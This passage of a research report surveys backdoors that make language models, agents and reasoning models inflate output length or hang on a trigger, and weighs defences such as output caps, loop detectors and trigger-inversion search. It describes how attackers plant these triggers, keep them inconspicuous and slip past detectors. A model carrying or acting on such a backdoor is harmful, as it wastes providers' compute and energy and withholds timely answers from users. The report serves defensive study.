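A model publisher controls the data, the training procedure and the finished weights, and can train the model not to stop when a trigger is added to the end of any request. Gao and colleagues tested two methods of doing this on four open models. The first changed only the training examples. The second also changed the training objective to make the end-of-sequence token less likely whenever the trigger was present. The table shows the second method's results on WizardLM, a set of varied instructions, with a maximum of 16,384 tokens. "Clean" models had the same fine-tuning without the poison.

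| Model | Quality out of 10, no trigger, clean → tampered | Tokens, no trigger, clean → tampered | Tokens with trigger, clean → tampered | Multiple with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.7 → 5.7 | 129 → 133 | 135 → 16,384 | 121 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 6.3 → 6.2 | 110 → 147 | 117 → 13,658 | 116 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 6.6 → 6.5 | 145 → 164 | 153 → 15,566 | 102 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.4 → 6.3 | 115 → 137 | 125 → 16,384 | 131 |

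When only the examples changed, output length with the trigger ranged from about 3,000 to 9,600 tokens. Changing the wording or position of the trigger made little difference, so a provider gains little by searching requests for one known phrase.

A buyer would not notice the tampering from the quality scores, but might from the answer lengths. Without the trigger, the tampered models in the table wrote 3 to 33% more tokens than the clean ones. On a second test set the change ranged from −14 to +37%, so some of the difference is noise. Still, a 33% rise on every ordinary request costs as much as a 116-fold rise on about 0.3% of them. Using ten times as many poisoned examples made the effect obvious, with LLaMA-2-7B's ordinary answers about three times as long as the clean model's. An attacker would not need that many, because a tenth of the original number still drove every triggered answer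 to the maximum length.

### Agents that get stuck

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a program interpreter or a web browser. Gao and colleagues trained three kinds of agent to get stuck when they encountered a trigger. Coding agents wrote a program that never finished. Agents operating a computer issued a command that waited for more than a day. Shopping agents kept trying to buy a product whose purchase button did not work. The attacker would have to place this product on the site beforehand.

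With the trigger, the coding agents did this in every test. The computer agents did it in 90% of tests with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100% with a 13-billion-parameter model, and the shopping agents did it in 97% and 100% respectively. None did it without the trigger. Ordinary performance changed little. On one benchmark, the smaller coding agent solved 19.1% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 19.2% for the clean version.

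An output cap would do little against the endless program or the waiting command, because the model's answers are short in both cases. The endless program ties up a processor after the model has finished writing, and the waiting command keeps a machine or session open while using hardly any computation. For these, the provider needs a time limit on each tool call. The shopping agent runs the model again at every attempt, so a limit on the number of steps would help there.

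### What an output cap saves

For plain text, the cap sets a firm bound on the damage. No request can generate more tokens than the cap allows, so

largest average token multiple = output cap ÷ normal mean length

This explains the 6.29-fold increase that Wang and colleagues measured for a version of P-DoS that makes a model repeat itself. The unaltered model averaged 325.5 tokens per answer, and the cap was 2,048. Since 2,048 ÷ 325.5 = 6.29, every triggered answer must have run to the cap. With a cap of 16,384, the largest possible increase would have been 50-fold. If triggered requests made up 1% of traffic and were otherwise typical, they would add at most 5% to the tokens generated under the lower cap and 49% under the higher one.

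Their timings are harder to interpret. The repetitive version took 9.51 times as long as the unaltered model, more than the length of its output explains. A second version, apparently the one with the altered training objective, took 3.04 times as long but generated only 2% more tokens. Something other than output length seems to have slowed these models, perhaps adapters that the researchers had not merged into the base weights. Gao and colleagues had seen multiples above 100 with their altered objective, so the second version's near-normal output length also shows that the attack does not always work in a new setup.

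A low cap also cuts off legitimate answers, and this is a bigger problem than it used to be. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 99.7% of answers in ShareGPT, an older collection of real chatbot conversations, are under 2,000 tokens. A cap of about that size would have cut off almost none of them. But in *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026), GPT-5's answers to ordinary requests averaged 1,933 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,066. If the lengths are spread fairly evenly around the mean, a cap of 2,048 would cut off more than 40% of them. Claude Sonnet averaged only 310 tokens on the same requests, so the same cap would rarely affect it.

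A cap therefore has to suit the model and the task. With GPT-5, even a 5,000-token cap would limit the multiple to 2.6, because its normal answers are long. With Claude Sonnet, the same cap would allow a multiple of 16. A summarising service can set its cap much lower than a service that drafts reports. When a cap cuts off a real answer, the user may ask for the rest, and the provider then pays to process the conversation again. An attacker can also send many requests that each stay within the cap. Providers therefore also need a total budget for each customer.

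Some providers may prefer a softer limit. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets a length limit for each user, at least twice the average output, and raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token once an answer passes it. The increase depends on how much less likely that token normally is than the most likely one, so it should be larger for a model trained to suppress it. The limit shrinks if the user's earlier requests looked like attacks. This makes sense against a hostile customer, but an honest customer may type a tampered model's trigger, and would then get shorter answers and a lower place in the queue.

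Asking for brevity is even easier, but it can make answers less complete. Feiglin and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder to be concise to each request. GPT-5's ordinary answers shrank from 1,933 to 1,365 tokens without losing quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash's shrank from 647 to 51, and the share of full answers fell from 93% to 55%. Neither model had been tampered with, and a model trained to suppress its end token might ignore the reminder. An instruction to be brief can also trigger a backdoor, as with one that Li and colleagues planted.

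### Detecting repetitive output

A model that cannot end its answer often starts to repeat itself. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe research suggesting that models repeat earlier text when they have no plausible continuation, and that each repetition makes the next more likely. The provider can therefore look for repetition in the output, whatever the trigger was.

In the simplest check, Wang and colleagues flagged an answer if more than 35% of its runs of three tokens or words were repeats. This flagged all 50 of the repetitive P-DoS answers and 4% of the unaltered model's answers. The false-alarm rate is low partly because they set the thresholds so that about 95% of normal answers would pass. Checking the requests worked much less well. A test for unnatural text flagged 8% of the triggered requests and 4% of normal ones, and a test for out-of-place words flagged 24%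 and 4%.

Counting runs can miss loops in which the wording varies. Yu and colleagues describe a model that kept explaining how to create the same database table, changing only the table's name. Their RecurrentDetector records which of the model's neurons are active at each token, then measures the share of these on-off states that match those at each other token. A token's best match is around 85% in normal text and above 95% in a loop. After about 400 tokens, a small classifier begins checking these values and can halt the answer. A check takes 0.36 milliseconds, while GPT-4o takes roughly 14 to 25 milliseconds to generate a token.

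The detector was tested on six open models, with ordinary conversations and nonsense prompts that sent unaltered models into loops. Its accuracy averaged 95.2%, but the share of loops it caught varied widely between models. It caught every loop in one model, 99% in Llama3-8B, 60% in Llama2-7B and only half in Llama2-13B, for an average of 83%. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal answers on average.

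When loops are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make the detector stop far more good answers than loops. Suppose 100,000 answers reach the check and 100 of them are loops. At the average rates, the detector would stop 83 loops and nearly 2,600 good answers. A provider might do better to track the number of alarms and investigate when it rises than to halt every flagged answer. Halting only after several consecutive alarms would also stop fewer good answers, but it would waste a few more tokens.

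Early stopping can save a lot. If the detector stopped 83% of triggered answers at 400 tokens and the rest ran to a cap of 2,048, the multiple in Wang and colleagues' setup would fall from 6.29 to about 2.1. With a cap of 16,384, it would still be about 9.6, because the 17% of answers the detector missed would produce most of the tokens. The detector also needs access to the model's internal values, which a provider hosting the weights has but a company using the model through someone else's service does not.

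Wang and colleagues also tried two detectors based on this method, and both caught all 50 repetitive P-DoS answers while flagging 6% of normal ones. However, they trained, calibrated and tested the detectors on answers to the same 50 queries, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on new traffic.

Both approaches rely on repetitive output. In the same comparison, simply telling the unaltered model to answer at length made it write 2.73 times as many tokens, adding explanations, examples and background. The repetition check flagged 2% of these answers, compared with 4% of normal ones. The two activation-based detectors flagged none and 12%. A supplier who trained a model to be long-winded, or to prolong its reasoning, could therefore raise costs without being detected by these methods. A provider can still compare answer lengths with those of a reference model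 on the same requests, but this works only if the tampering also affects requests without a trigger.

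## Reasoning models trained to overthink

A dishonest supplier can use reasoning models to lengthen output without obvious repetition. These language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The steps help with problems such as mathematics and programming, but they can make the output much longer. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that reasoning models can use more than seven times as many tokens as other models on the same task.

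OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users the reasoning tokens, as Kumar and colleagues point out, so two answers that look identical to a user can cost very different amounts to produce. A provider that runs the weights itself can read and count every token, but a high count is hard to interpret because long reasoning is often legitimate. A 10,000-token trace may be wasteful on one question and necessary for the right answer on another, and an accuracy test that marks only final answers does not distinguish these cases.

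### Redundant checking that an attacker can turn up

Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *BadReasoner*, planted a backdoor whose effect an attacker can adjust. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a tampered model on a public hub, waits for someone to deploy it, and then sends requests containing the trigger. The number of times the trigger appears sets how many rounds of redundant checking the model adds. To teach this behaviour, they had another language model add one or two unnecessary checks to correct worked solutions without changing the final answers. In a follow-up, they trained models on up to three repetitions of the trigger, and a fourth repetition made the output even longer.

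The experiments covered five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: three smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, plus Marco-o1 and QwQ-32B. Each model answered 100 questions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), Math-500 (harder mathematics) and CoT-Flan (common sense and logic). The table compares each tampered model with the same model fine-tuned on clean examples, and gives the range across the five.

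| Questions | Token multiple, no trigger | Trigger once | Trigger twice | Accuracy change, trigger twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9–1.3 | 2.2–2.4 | 2.9–3.5 | 0 to +19 points |
| Math-500 | 0.9–1.1 | 2.8–3.2 | 3.1–3.9 | +28 to +36 points |
| CoT-Flan | 1.2–1.7 | 3.9–4.4 | 5.4–5.8 | 0 to +28 points |

Yi and colleagues say that output lengths are basically unchanged without a trigger. That is fair for Math-500, but on CoT-Flan all five tampered models wrote 22 to 74% more than their clean counterparts. The extra cost is small because those answers are only about 50 tokens long, but a provider with the clean version could still notice the increase without knowing the trigger.

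The rise in accuracy is odd because the extra checks are supposed to be redundant. On Math-500, the clean models solved 28 to 50% of the problems, while the tampered models solved 61 to 78% when the trigger was given twice. Yi and colleagues suggest that the additional reasoning helped. It likely had room to help because the clean models had learned from short solutions and wrote only about 250 tokens per problem.

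Other measurements suggest that this is far below normal. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, without fine-tuning, averaged 917 tokens on the easiest MATH-500 problems and solved 91% of them. Yi and colleagues' tampered version averaged 859 tokens on MATH-500 with the trigger given twice. The two groups used different questions, but even the triggered model seems to have reasoned no longer than the original download. The trigger triples the cost relative to one reference model, but may add nothing relative to the original.

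An adjustable trigger also helps an attacker avoid notice. If output doubled in length on a few requests, the increase would look like the ordinary variation between easy and hard questions.

### Padding before the reasoning starts

*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with less access, who can change part of the fine-tuning data but not the training procedure. When the trigger is present, the tampered model first writes a long, fluent passage of general remarks that add no concrete step, and then works through the problem. The triggers are unusually worded requests for careful reasoning, so a filter that looks for meaningless text would probably miss them.

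They tested six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using two lengths of padding. The longer padding made reasoning 11 to 18 times as long on MATH-500 and 51 to 64 times as long on GSM8K, where reasoning is normally shorter. For a 32-billion-parameter model running on four GPUs, they estimate that a typical response grew from about 300 tokens to 10,000. The longer response took three to five minutes instead of five to ten seconds and used about 26 times as much energy.

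Each evaluation behind these figures used only 15 inputs, and Liu and colleagues removed outliers and degenerate traces before computing the results. Even if the trigger works on all 15 inputs, the true success rate could be as low as 82% at the 95% confidence level.

The claim that answers stay the same holds better for large models than for small ones. With the longer padding on GSM8K, the reported change in accuracy is zero for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models but −82% and −86% for two of the smaller ones. A negative number would be an improvement under the paper's formula, but a loss seems more likely because models of this kind normally solve most GSM8K problems. Either way, a buyer who tested these small models with the trigger would see that the answers had changed.

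Liu and colleagues also compared BadThink with OverThink, which needs no access to training. An OverThink attacker hides a decoy problem, such as a Sudoku, in a web page or document that the model will read. The model solves the decoy in its reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual. The comparison tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 50 samples of mathematics problems. Reasoning was more than twice the clean median length in 94% of BadThink runs and 20% of OverThink runs. Many BadThink traces passed 10,000 tokens, while nearly all OverThink traces stayed under 3,000.

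The gap is too wide to be chance. On this model and these problems, behaviour trained into the weights appeared far more reliably than behaviour induced by added text. But the test does not show that OverThink is weak in general, because Kumar and colleagues designed it for questions that a model answers from retrieved text, where normal reasoning is short. They measured 13-fold and 46-fold increases on two sets of such questions. When they compared it with three rival methods on this kind of question, OverThink increased reasoning 14.6-fold and none of the rivals doubled it. A decoy adds a certain amount of work, so the multiple depends on the starting length. An extra 2,000 tokens makes a 500-token trace five times as long but a 3,000-token trace only 1.7 times as long.

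The 94% also counts only runs that contained the trigger, so it does not say how often a deployed model would overthink.

The BadThink figures also lack a control, because they compare a tampered model that received the trigger with a clean model that did not. The trigger asks for careful reasoning, so it might make a clean model write more too. Yi and colleagues gave the trigger to both tampered and clean models and found that the clean ones hardly changed. The trigger's wording alone is unlikely to produce 10,000 tokens, but it could account for some of the runs that only just passed twice the median.

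### Reasoning that never ends

In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' deadlock paper, the attacker modifies a popular open model and republishes it, perhaps as an improved version. The modification affects only the model's internal representation of a single token, which acts as the trigger. After a provider deploys the model, the attacker sends requests containing that token. The model then keeps reconsidering, writing variations of "but wait" until it reaches the token limit without answering.

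The researchers tested four reasoning models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics questions. Every triggered run reached the 4,000-token limit. The unmodified models averaged 525 to 1,631 tokens and reached the limit in 0 to 14% of runs. For two of the models, the researchers also raised the limit to 20,000 tokens and added AIME 2024, a set of very hard competition problems. 93 to 100% of triggered runs still reached the new limit.

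Requests without the trigger token go through the same calculations as before, so any difference in accuracy is noise. One tampered model's accuracy fell from 86% to 76% on a test of 50 questions, but rose from 81.6% to 84.0% on 500 questions from the same benchmark. Small accuracy tests cannot reliably reveal this kind of tampering. Comparing the model file with the original publisher's copy would reveal it quickly and conclusively, because one entry in the table of token representations, and nothing else, differs.

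The deadlock is easier to notice than BadThink's padding, because a user who waits minutes for no answer is likely to complain. Its output is also very repetitive, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that providers could monitor for repetition, because checking every step would slow down all requests. Yu and colleagues' loop detector is fast, which suggests that the overhead can be small.

### Why a long trace proves little

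Reasoning models also overthink without tampering. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) reports that accuracy usually rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. Wrong answers often have longer traces than right ones. On trivial problems, a reasoning model may write tens or hundreds of times as much as an ordinary language model, for little gain. If a question lacks a necessary fact, the model may notice this early but keep speculating about what the user meant.

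The length of a reasoning trace also doesn't match how difficult a person would find the problem. Kumar and colleagues found that three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a simple Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Research that Hu and colleagues review suggests that length often depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data. A huge trace for a simple-looking question is therefore wasteful, but not necessarily a sign of tampering.

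A rising average token count is ambiguous too, because it can come from a harder mix of questions. One unmodified model in the deadlock experiments averaged 709 tokens on GSM8K and 12,367 on AIME. If 10% of a provider's requests were as hard as AIME and the rest as easy as GSM8K, that model would average about 1,900 tokens. If the share of hard requests grew to 25%, its average would nearly double to about 3,600.

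To remove the effect of question difficulty, the provider can send the same questions to the delivered model and a reference model, then compare output lengths separately for easy and hard questions. It sends each question several times because output varies from run to run. Since both models receive identical requests, a consistent difference in length must come from the models or their settings.

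Easy questions show the attack most clearly. At the 20,000-token limit, the deadlock trigger made that same model's output 28 times as long on GSM8K but only 1.6 times as long on AIME, where the clean model's output was already long. A test with only hard problems could almost hide the attack. As before, the comparison can miss a backdoor if the test questions do not contain the trigger.

A difference in reasoning length at matched difficulty does not establish intent, because an honest supplier's model would also reason at length if it had been fine-tuned on long solutions. A large increase that depends on one arbitrary phrase is harder to explain innocently, particularly if the phrase has no such effect on the reference model.

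The style of the reasoning is a weaker sign of tampering than its length. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation. It distinguished BadThink's traces from clean ones with 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They present this as evidence that the attack is stealthy, but the classifier did not use the total number of tokens, which the attack increases at least tenfold in most of their tests.

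### Budgets, early stopping and other defences

A reasoning budget limits how many tokens a model can use for reasoning. Like an output cap, it bounds the loss whatever the attacker did. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the deadlock could make the GSM8K answers at most 5.6 times as long, instead of 28 times.

A 4,000-token budget would also cut off much useful work on hard questions. The two unmodified models that Zhang and colleagues ran on AIME averaged about 12,000 tokens, and 13% and 17% of their runs had not finished at 20,000. Some efficiency methods set a larger budget for questions that look harder, which should reduce this loss, but a provider should not rely on the suspect model to judge difficulty.

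The position of the waste also affects what a token budget cuts off. Yi and colleagues trained their models to put the superfluous checks after a correct solution, so cutting them off would do little harm. But their triggered traces averaged under 900 tokens, and few providers would set a reasoning model's budget that low. BadThink's padding comes before the useful reasoning, so a tight budget would keep the padding and cut off the reasoning.

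Early stopping ends the reasoning when the model's confidence in its answer appears high. It might work on BadReasoner's extra checks, which come after the model has solved the problem. It would probably do little about BadThink's opening passage, which comes before any answer, or about a deadlocked model that never settles on one. None of the three tampering papers tested early stopping. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), which is about costly prompts, proposes stopping when the reasoning has converged and watching for an unusual number of words such as "but" and "maybe".

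Most methods for shortening reasoning are designed for efficiency and not to counter an attacker, as Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of resource consumption threats. Those tested on tampered models did badly. Yi and colleagues instructed their models to be as concise as possible, but when the trigger was given twice, output shrank by only 4 to 16% and was still about two and a half times as long as without the trigger. In the deadlock experiments, every triggered run still reached the limit with each of the three methods tried, two that prompt for brief reasoning and one that skips the reasoning section.

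Defences that do assume an attacker are rarer, and they mostly assume a different one:

- **Further training on clean data** is a standard attempt to remove a backdoor. Yi and colleagues tried it with 100 new examples, and output still grew with the strength of the trigger. They had used 200 poisoned examples to plant the backdoor, so a longer repair might do better.
- ***Critical-CoT*** (2026) teaches a model to recognise and reject malicious instructions that would corrupt its reasoning. BadReasoner and BadThink add text that is mostly correct or harmless, which may give such a model nothing to reject.
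- **Defences against OverThink** have to deal with decoys in the input. Kumar and colleagues found existing ones largely ineffective or harmful to performance on the task.

*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a method designed to avoid cutting off useful work. RADAR tracks how much of the model's attention goes to the user's request and how much to the text the model has already written. A small classifier uses this to identify whether the model is answering directly, reflecting usefully, reflecting too much or looping. The classifier averaged 89.8% across five models on micro-F1, a measure of correct classification. When RADAR detects a problem, it shifts the model's attention back towards a normal pattern and lets the reasoning continue.

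This lowered the share of looping runs by an average of 9.8 percentage points and left performance on ordinary requests largely intact. RADAR's threat model covers runaway reasoning that starts by itself or from a hostile prompt, not tampered weights. Like Yu and colleagues' detector, RADAR needs access to the model's internal values.

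## Summaries that grow when a trigger appears

A backdoor can raise costs even when every answer stays coherent and well below any sensible output cap. Li and colleagues planted backdoors, which they call Trojans, in models that summarise documents. Their paper also presents a detector and a repair, so it gives an unusually full account of what an attacker gains and the resources a defender needs.

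### From a sentence to a paragraph

The model receives a document with an instruction to summarise it either briefly or at length. The attacker, who contributes fine-tuning examples, adds a trigger to 2% of the requests for a brief summary and pairs those requests with long summaries. The model learns to follow requests for brevity unless the trigger is present.

Li and colleagues tested two sizes each of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on summarizing news articles and documents describing civil-rights lawsuits. In the training data, the brief summaries averaged 65 tokens for news articles and 30 for lawsuits, while the long ones averaged 200 and 157. One trigger was the word "seriously" and another was a three-word phrase containing it, neither of which relates to length. The table gives averages over 200 test documents and ten training runs, with the one-word trigger first.

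| Model | Legal cases, length multiple with trigger | News, length multiple with trigger | Length without trigger, relative to a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.7 and 6.8 | 1.9 and 2.3 | 1.05–1.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 and 7.3 | 1.6 and 2.2 | 1.02–1.12 |
| Gemma3-1B | 6.2 and 6.7 | 1.9 and 1.9 | 0.95–1.06 |
| Gemma3-12B | 6.4 and 7.0 | 2.1 and 2.0 | 0.98–1.09 |

When clean models received the three-word phrase, their summaries stayed between 99.7% and 106.4% of the usual length, so the wording alone does not explain the increase. Without the trigger, some poisoned models wrote slightly more than clean ones and some slightly less, so a provider who compared only ordinary requests would have little evidence of tampering.

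This attack cannot produce runaway output, because it only swaps one acceptable kind of answer for another. On legal cases, the trigger lengthened summaries about as much as openly asking for detail, which made clean models write 5.5 to 8.3 times as much. On news, summaries with the trigger were less than 3.1 times as long as those without it, though the long training summaries were 3.1 times as long as the brief ones. Either the trigger failed on some articles or it produced summaries of medium length.

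Li and colleagues also had another language model rate how well each summary agreed with its source, on a scale from 1 to 5. The longer, triggered summaries averaged 4.3 to 4.4, slightly above the brief summaries from the same models. A person who asked for one sentence and got a paragraph would notice, but might assume the model had made an ordinary mistake. In an automated pipeline, perhaps nobody would check the length of the summaries.

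At the Claude Fable 5.2 rates, making a summary seven times as long raises the cost of a request from about 1.0 cent to 1.7 cents, because the bill also covers the input, and the legal documents averaged 1,108 tokens. The provider's energy use per request rises almost sevenfold if an output token takes 850 times the energy of an input token, as in Ruf and Detyniecki's tests of single requests. At that ratio, reading the whole document uses about as much energy as writing 1.3 tokens.

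### Honest users who set off the backdoor

Few people would add the three-word phrase to a request for a summary, so an attacker would probably have to send it. A third trigger doesn't require the attacker to send anything. Li and colleagues poisoned requests that began with "briefly", while the clean examples used "tersely". Afterwards the two Qwen models responded to "tersely" as before, but when asked to summarise a legal case briefly they wrote 6.8 and 7.1 times as much. The effect also spread to other words, including "succinctly", "compactly" and "shortly". Users who want a short answer get a long one and may well ask again, which adds to the cost.

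Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, had already distinguished triggering by an attacker from accidental triggering by an innocent user, which is more likely when the trigger is short and common. They planted a backdoor that made a small model classify negative reviews as positive when the request contained the phrase "your honest opinion". The backdoor still worked on at least 93% of negative reviews in each of four test sets when "truthful" or "sincere" replaced "honest", and on 67 to 96% when "candid" replaced it. They suggest that the model represents these synonyms in nearly the same way.

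The effects of trigger fragments are less predictable. In the same study, one word from a three-word trigger worked only 8 to 24% of the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which covers models with up to 14 billion parameters, reports that partial or corrupted triggers often worked at high rates and a single token was enough in some models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers.

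The extra cost depends on how often requests contain the trigger words. If a tenth of the requests for brief summaries contain "briefly" or a close synonym, and each of these produces seven times the normal output, total output rises by a factor of 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6. If the provider's own prompt template contains the word, every request is affected and the factor is 7.

Testers can also find a trigger that honest users set off by accident. A provider can ask for short summaries of the same documents in a dozen ordinary phrasings and compare the lengths. Some variation is normal, but a sevenfold difference between two phrasings would be abnormal.

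Anyone who has the fine-tuning data should also be able to spot the poisoned examples easily, because each pairs a request for a short answer with one several times too long. Counting words can then help identify the trigger. In one of Raghuram and colleagues' tests, with 5% of the positive reviews poisoned, the trigger was the most over-represented word among the positive examples. Often, though, the provider receives only the finished model.

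### Searching for an unknown phrase

Trigger recovery, also called trigger inversion, means working out the trigger from the model itself. The provider needs some clean documents with brief and long summaries. The obvious approach is to try many phrases and see which makes the summaries longest. For a candidate phrase z, Li and colleagues calculate

ΔL(z) = average over documents x of [ |M(x, z)| − ℓ(x) ]

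where |M(x, z)| is the number of tokens the model writes for document x when the instruction contains z, and ℓ(x) is the length of the normal brief summary. In words, ΔL is the average number of tokens that the phrase adds.

ΔL alone is nearly useless because the phrases that add the most tokens are requests for more text, such as "exhaustive" and "amplify", which lengthen the answers of any working summariser. A search based only on ΔL flagged 70% to 100% of clean models as poisoned. In one poisoned model, its top candidates included "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed", while the trigger word "seriously" ranked 150th.

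The detector therefore subtracts a penalty for phrases that openly ask for length:

J(z) = ΔL(z) − λ × S(z)

S(z) = average of cos[ φ(x, z) − φ(x, brief), φ(x′, long) − φ(x, brief) ]

Here φ is the list of numbers in one of the model's internal layers after it has read the whole prompt. The first difference is the change in φ when the candidate phrase is present. The second is the change in φ between a request for a brief summary and an open request for a long one, where x′ may be a different document. Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. S is high when a phrase affects the model in the same way as an open request for detail, and the constant λ sets how heavily this similarity counts against the phrase.

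In the same poisoned model, λ was 500. "Expanded" added 240.2 tokens and had a similarity of 0.124, so its score was 240.2 − 62 = 178.2. "Seriously" added only 221.2 tokens, but its similarity was 0.073, giving 221.2 − 36.5 = 184.7. It rose from 150th to 7th, and "Expanded" fell from 1st to 100th. The remaining steps show why a place in the top ten matters:

1. Score every English token in the vocabulary as a one-token phrase. There are about 41,000 for Qwen3 and 53,000 for Gemma 3.
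2. Keep the ten best.
3. Extend each of the ten with every token in turn, trying each position, and keep the ten best results.
4. Repeat until an extra token improves the best score by less than 10%, then drop that token.
5. Declare the model poisoned if the winning phrase adds more tokens than a set threshold. The penalty guides the search but plays no part in this last comparison.

The penalty adapts class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) developed for image classifiers in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Many detectors score each class by how easily images can be altered so that the model assigns them to it, and treat an unusually high score as suspicious. Some clean classes also score high because their ordinary features are so distinctive. The backdoor's target class gets its score from both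 ordinary features and the trigger. CSO steers the search for alterations away from the directions associated with ordinary features, so clean classes lose most of their score while the target class keeps the part that comes from the trigger.

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models that classify text. In a poisoned classifier of film reviews, its method moved "seriously" from 830th to 2nd among the candidates for the "positive" label, above many words that simply sound positive. In the summariser, long summaries replace the target class.

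The provider still has to choose the internal layer, λ and the threshold without knowing whether the model is poisoned. Li and colleagues make ten copies of the model, plant a length backdoor of their own in five, and lightly train the other five on clean examples. They then pick the settings that best recover the planted trigger and separate the two groups. If the supplier had already planted a backdoor, the five "clean" copies may still contain it, which could distort the threshold.

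### Detection and repair

With the penalty, the detector flagged 8 to 10 of every 10 poisoned models and 0 to 3 of every 10 clean ones, depending on the model, documents and trigger. In total, it caught 193 of 200 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 13 of 80 clean ones. If one in a hundred supplied models were poisoned, a provider would get about 17 false alarms for each real detection. An alarm therefore calls for further checks, such as trying the recovered phrase on a reference model.

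The detector recovered the one-word trigger in every poisoned model. For the three-word phrase, it found 80 to 100% of the tokens, while the search without the penalty found 23 to 63%. For "Briefly", which is two tokens long, the detector found 14 to 19 of the 20 tokens across ten models of each type, while the search without the penalty found none.

Repairing the model takes little training once the phrase has been recovered. Li and colleagues inserted the phrase into 150 clean requests for brief summaries and 150 for long ones, left the correct answers unchanged, and lightly retrained the model. This is a form of unlearning, in which further training removes one specific behaviour. When they tested the attacker's actual trigger afterwards, summaries were 100.2 to 113.5% of their normal length, down from as much as 727%. The recovered phrases were not always exact, so an approximate one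 seems to be enough.

Retraining without a candidate trigger works much less well, at least in an older experiment. Raghuram and colleagues took a sentiment model that had been backdoored with poisoned film reviews and retrained it on 20,000 clean reviews of other kinds. The trigger nearly stopped working on three of four test sets, but it still worked 72 to 86% of the time on film reviews. Retraining on 100,000 clean reviews lowered that to 53%.

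Li and colleagues report the repair only for the two neutral triggers, not for "briefly", which honest users would set off. "Briefly" may also be harder to remove because its synonyms work too. Experiments on image classifiers give some reason for concern about such repairs. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that retraining on substitute triggers found by a search left success rates above 95% for three of the attacks tested on CIFAR-10. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports that gradient ascent, a different unlearning method, can redirect a trigger to another wrong label instead of disabling it. After a repair, a provider should therefore measure summary lengths again with both the recovered phrase and its synonyms.

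### About 65 GPU-hours per model

The search is slow because it generates real summaries for every candidate. Call the time for one pass through the vocabulary T. The two-token round extends ten candidates in two positions each, which takes 20T, and the three-token round takes 30T. Finding a three-token trigger therefore costs

T + 20T + 30T = 51T

Choosing the settings takes more compute than the search itself. The planted trigger has two tokens, so each of the ten copies needs T + 20T = 21T, or 210T for all of them. The total is 261T. On one Nvidia A100 GPU, Li and colleagues measured T at between 7 and 20 minutes. At 15 minutes, 261 scans take about 65 GPU-hours, and the full range of T gives 30 to 87 GPU-hours. Ten GPUs in parallel would finish in about six and a half hours. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour, the scans would cost just under $200, which is small next to the running costs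 of a busy service.

The real figure is probably higher. The published algorithm has to try a fourth token to establish that three are enough, and that round adds 40T, or ten hours. The total also leaves out the time needed to fine-tune ten copies, which would be substantial for a model much larger than the 12 billion parameters tested. The detector also treats a phrase added to the instruction and a word that replaces "tersely" as separate cases, so a provider who does not know which to expect has to search for both.

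Longer triggers take even more time to find. Finding a five-token phrase takes 141T, or 35 hours at 15 minutes a scan, not counting time spent on settings. The search can also miss a trigger whose individual words do little on their own, because it builds the phrase one token at a time. Raghuram and colleagues warned of this after their tests with partial triggers.

The search can be much faster for classifiers. In the *CSO-LLM* experiments, searching token by token took 1,400 minutes on a small model, while adjusting the model's numerical representation of the phrase took 20. The faster method detects a backdoor without identifying the trigger. It measures how a tiny change in the input shifts the probability of a label. The length of a generated answer is a whole number of tokens and does not respond smoothly to tiny changes, so the method cannot be applied directly to backdoors that lengthen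 summaries.

### Models without a fixed task

The detector needs a task with two recognisable kinds of answer, and clean examples of both. Summarisation fits this well. A general assistant's answers have no single normal length, since one question may need a word and another several pages. *CSO-LLM* leaves backdoors in such free-form generation to future work and calls them the hardest version of the problem.

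An attacker could also try to exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that openly suggests the desired behaviour. This worked against the classifier version, which missed all ten models poisoned with the phrase "fabulous magnificent" to produce positive labels. This tactic is less useful for raising costs, because an explicit request for length already makes a clean model write more.

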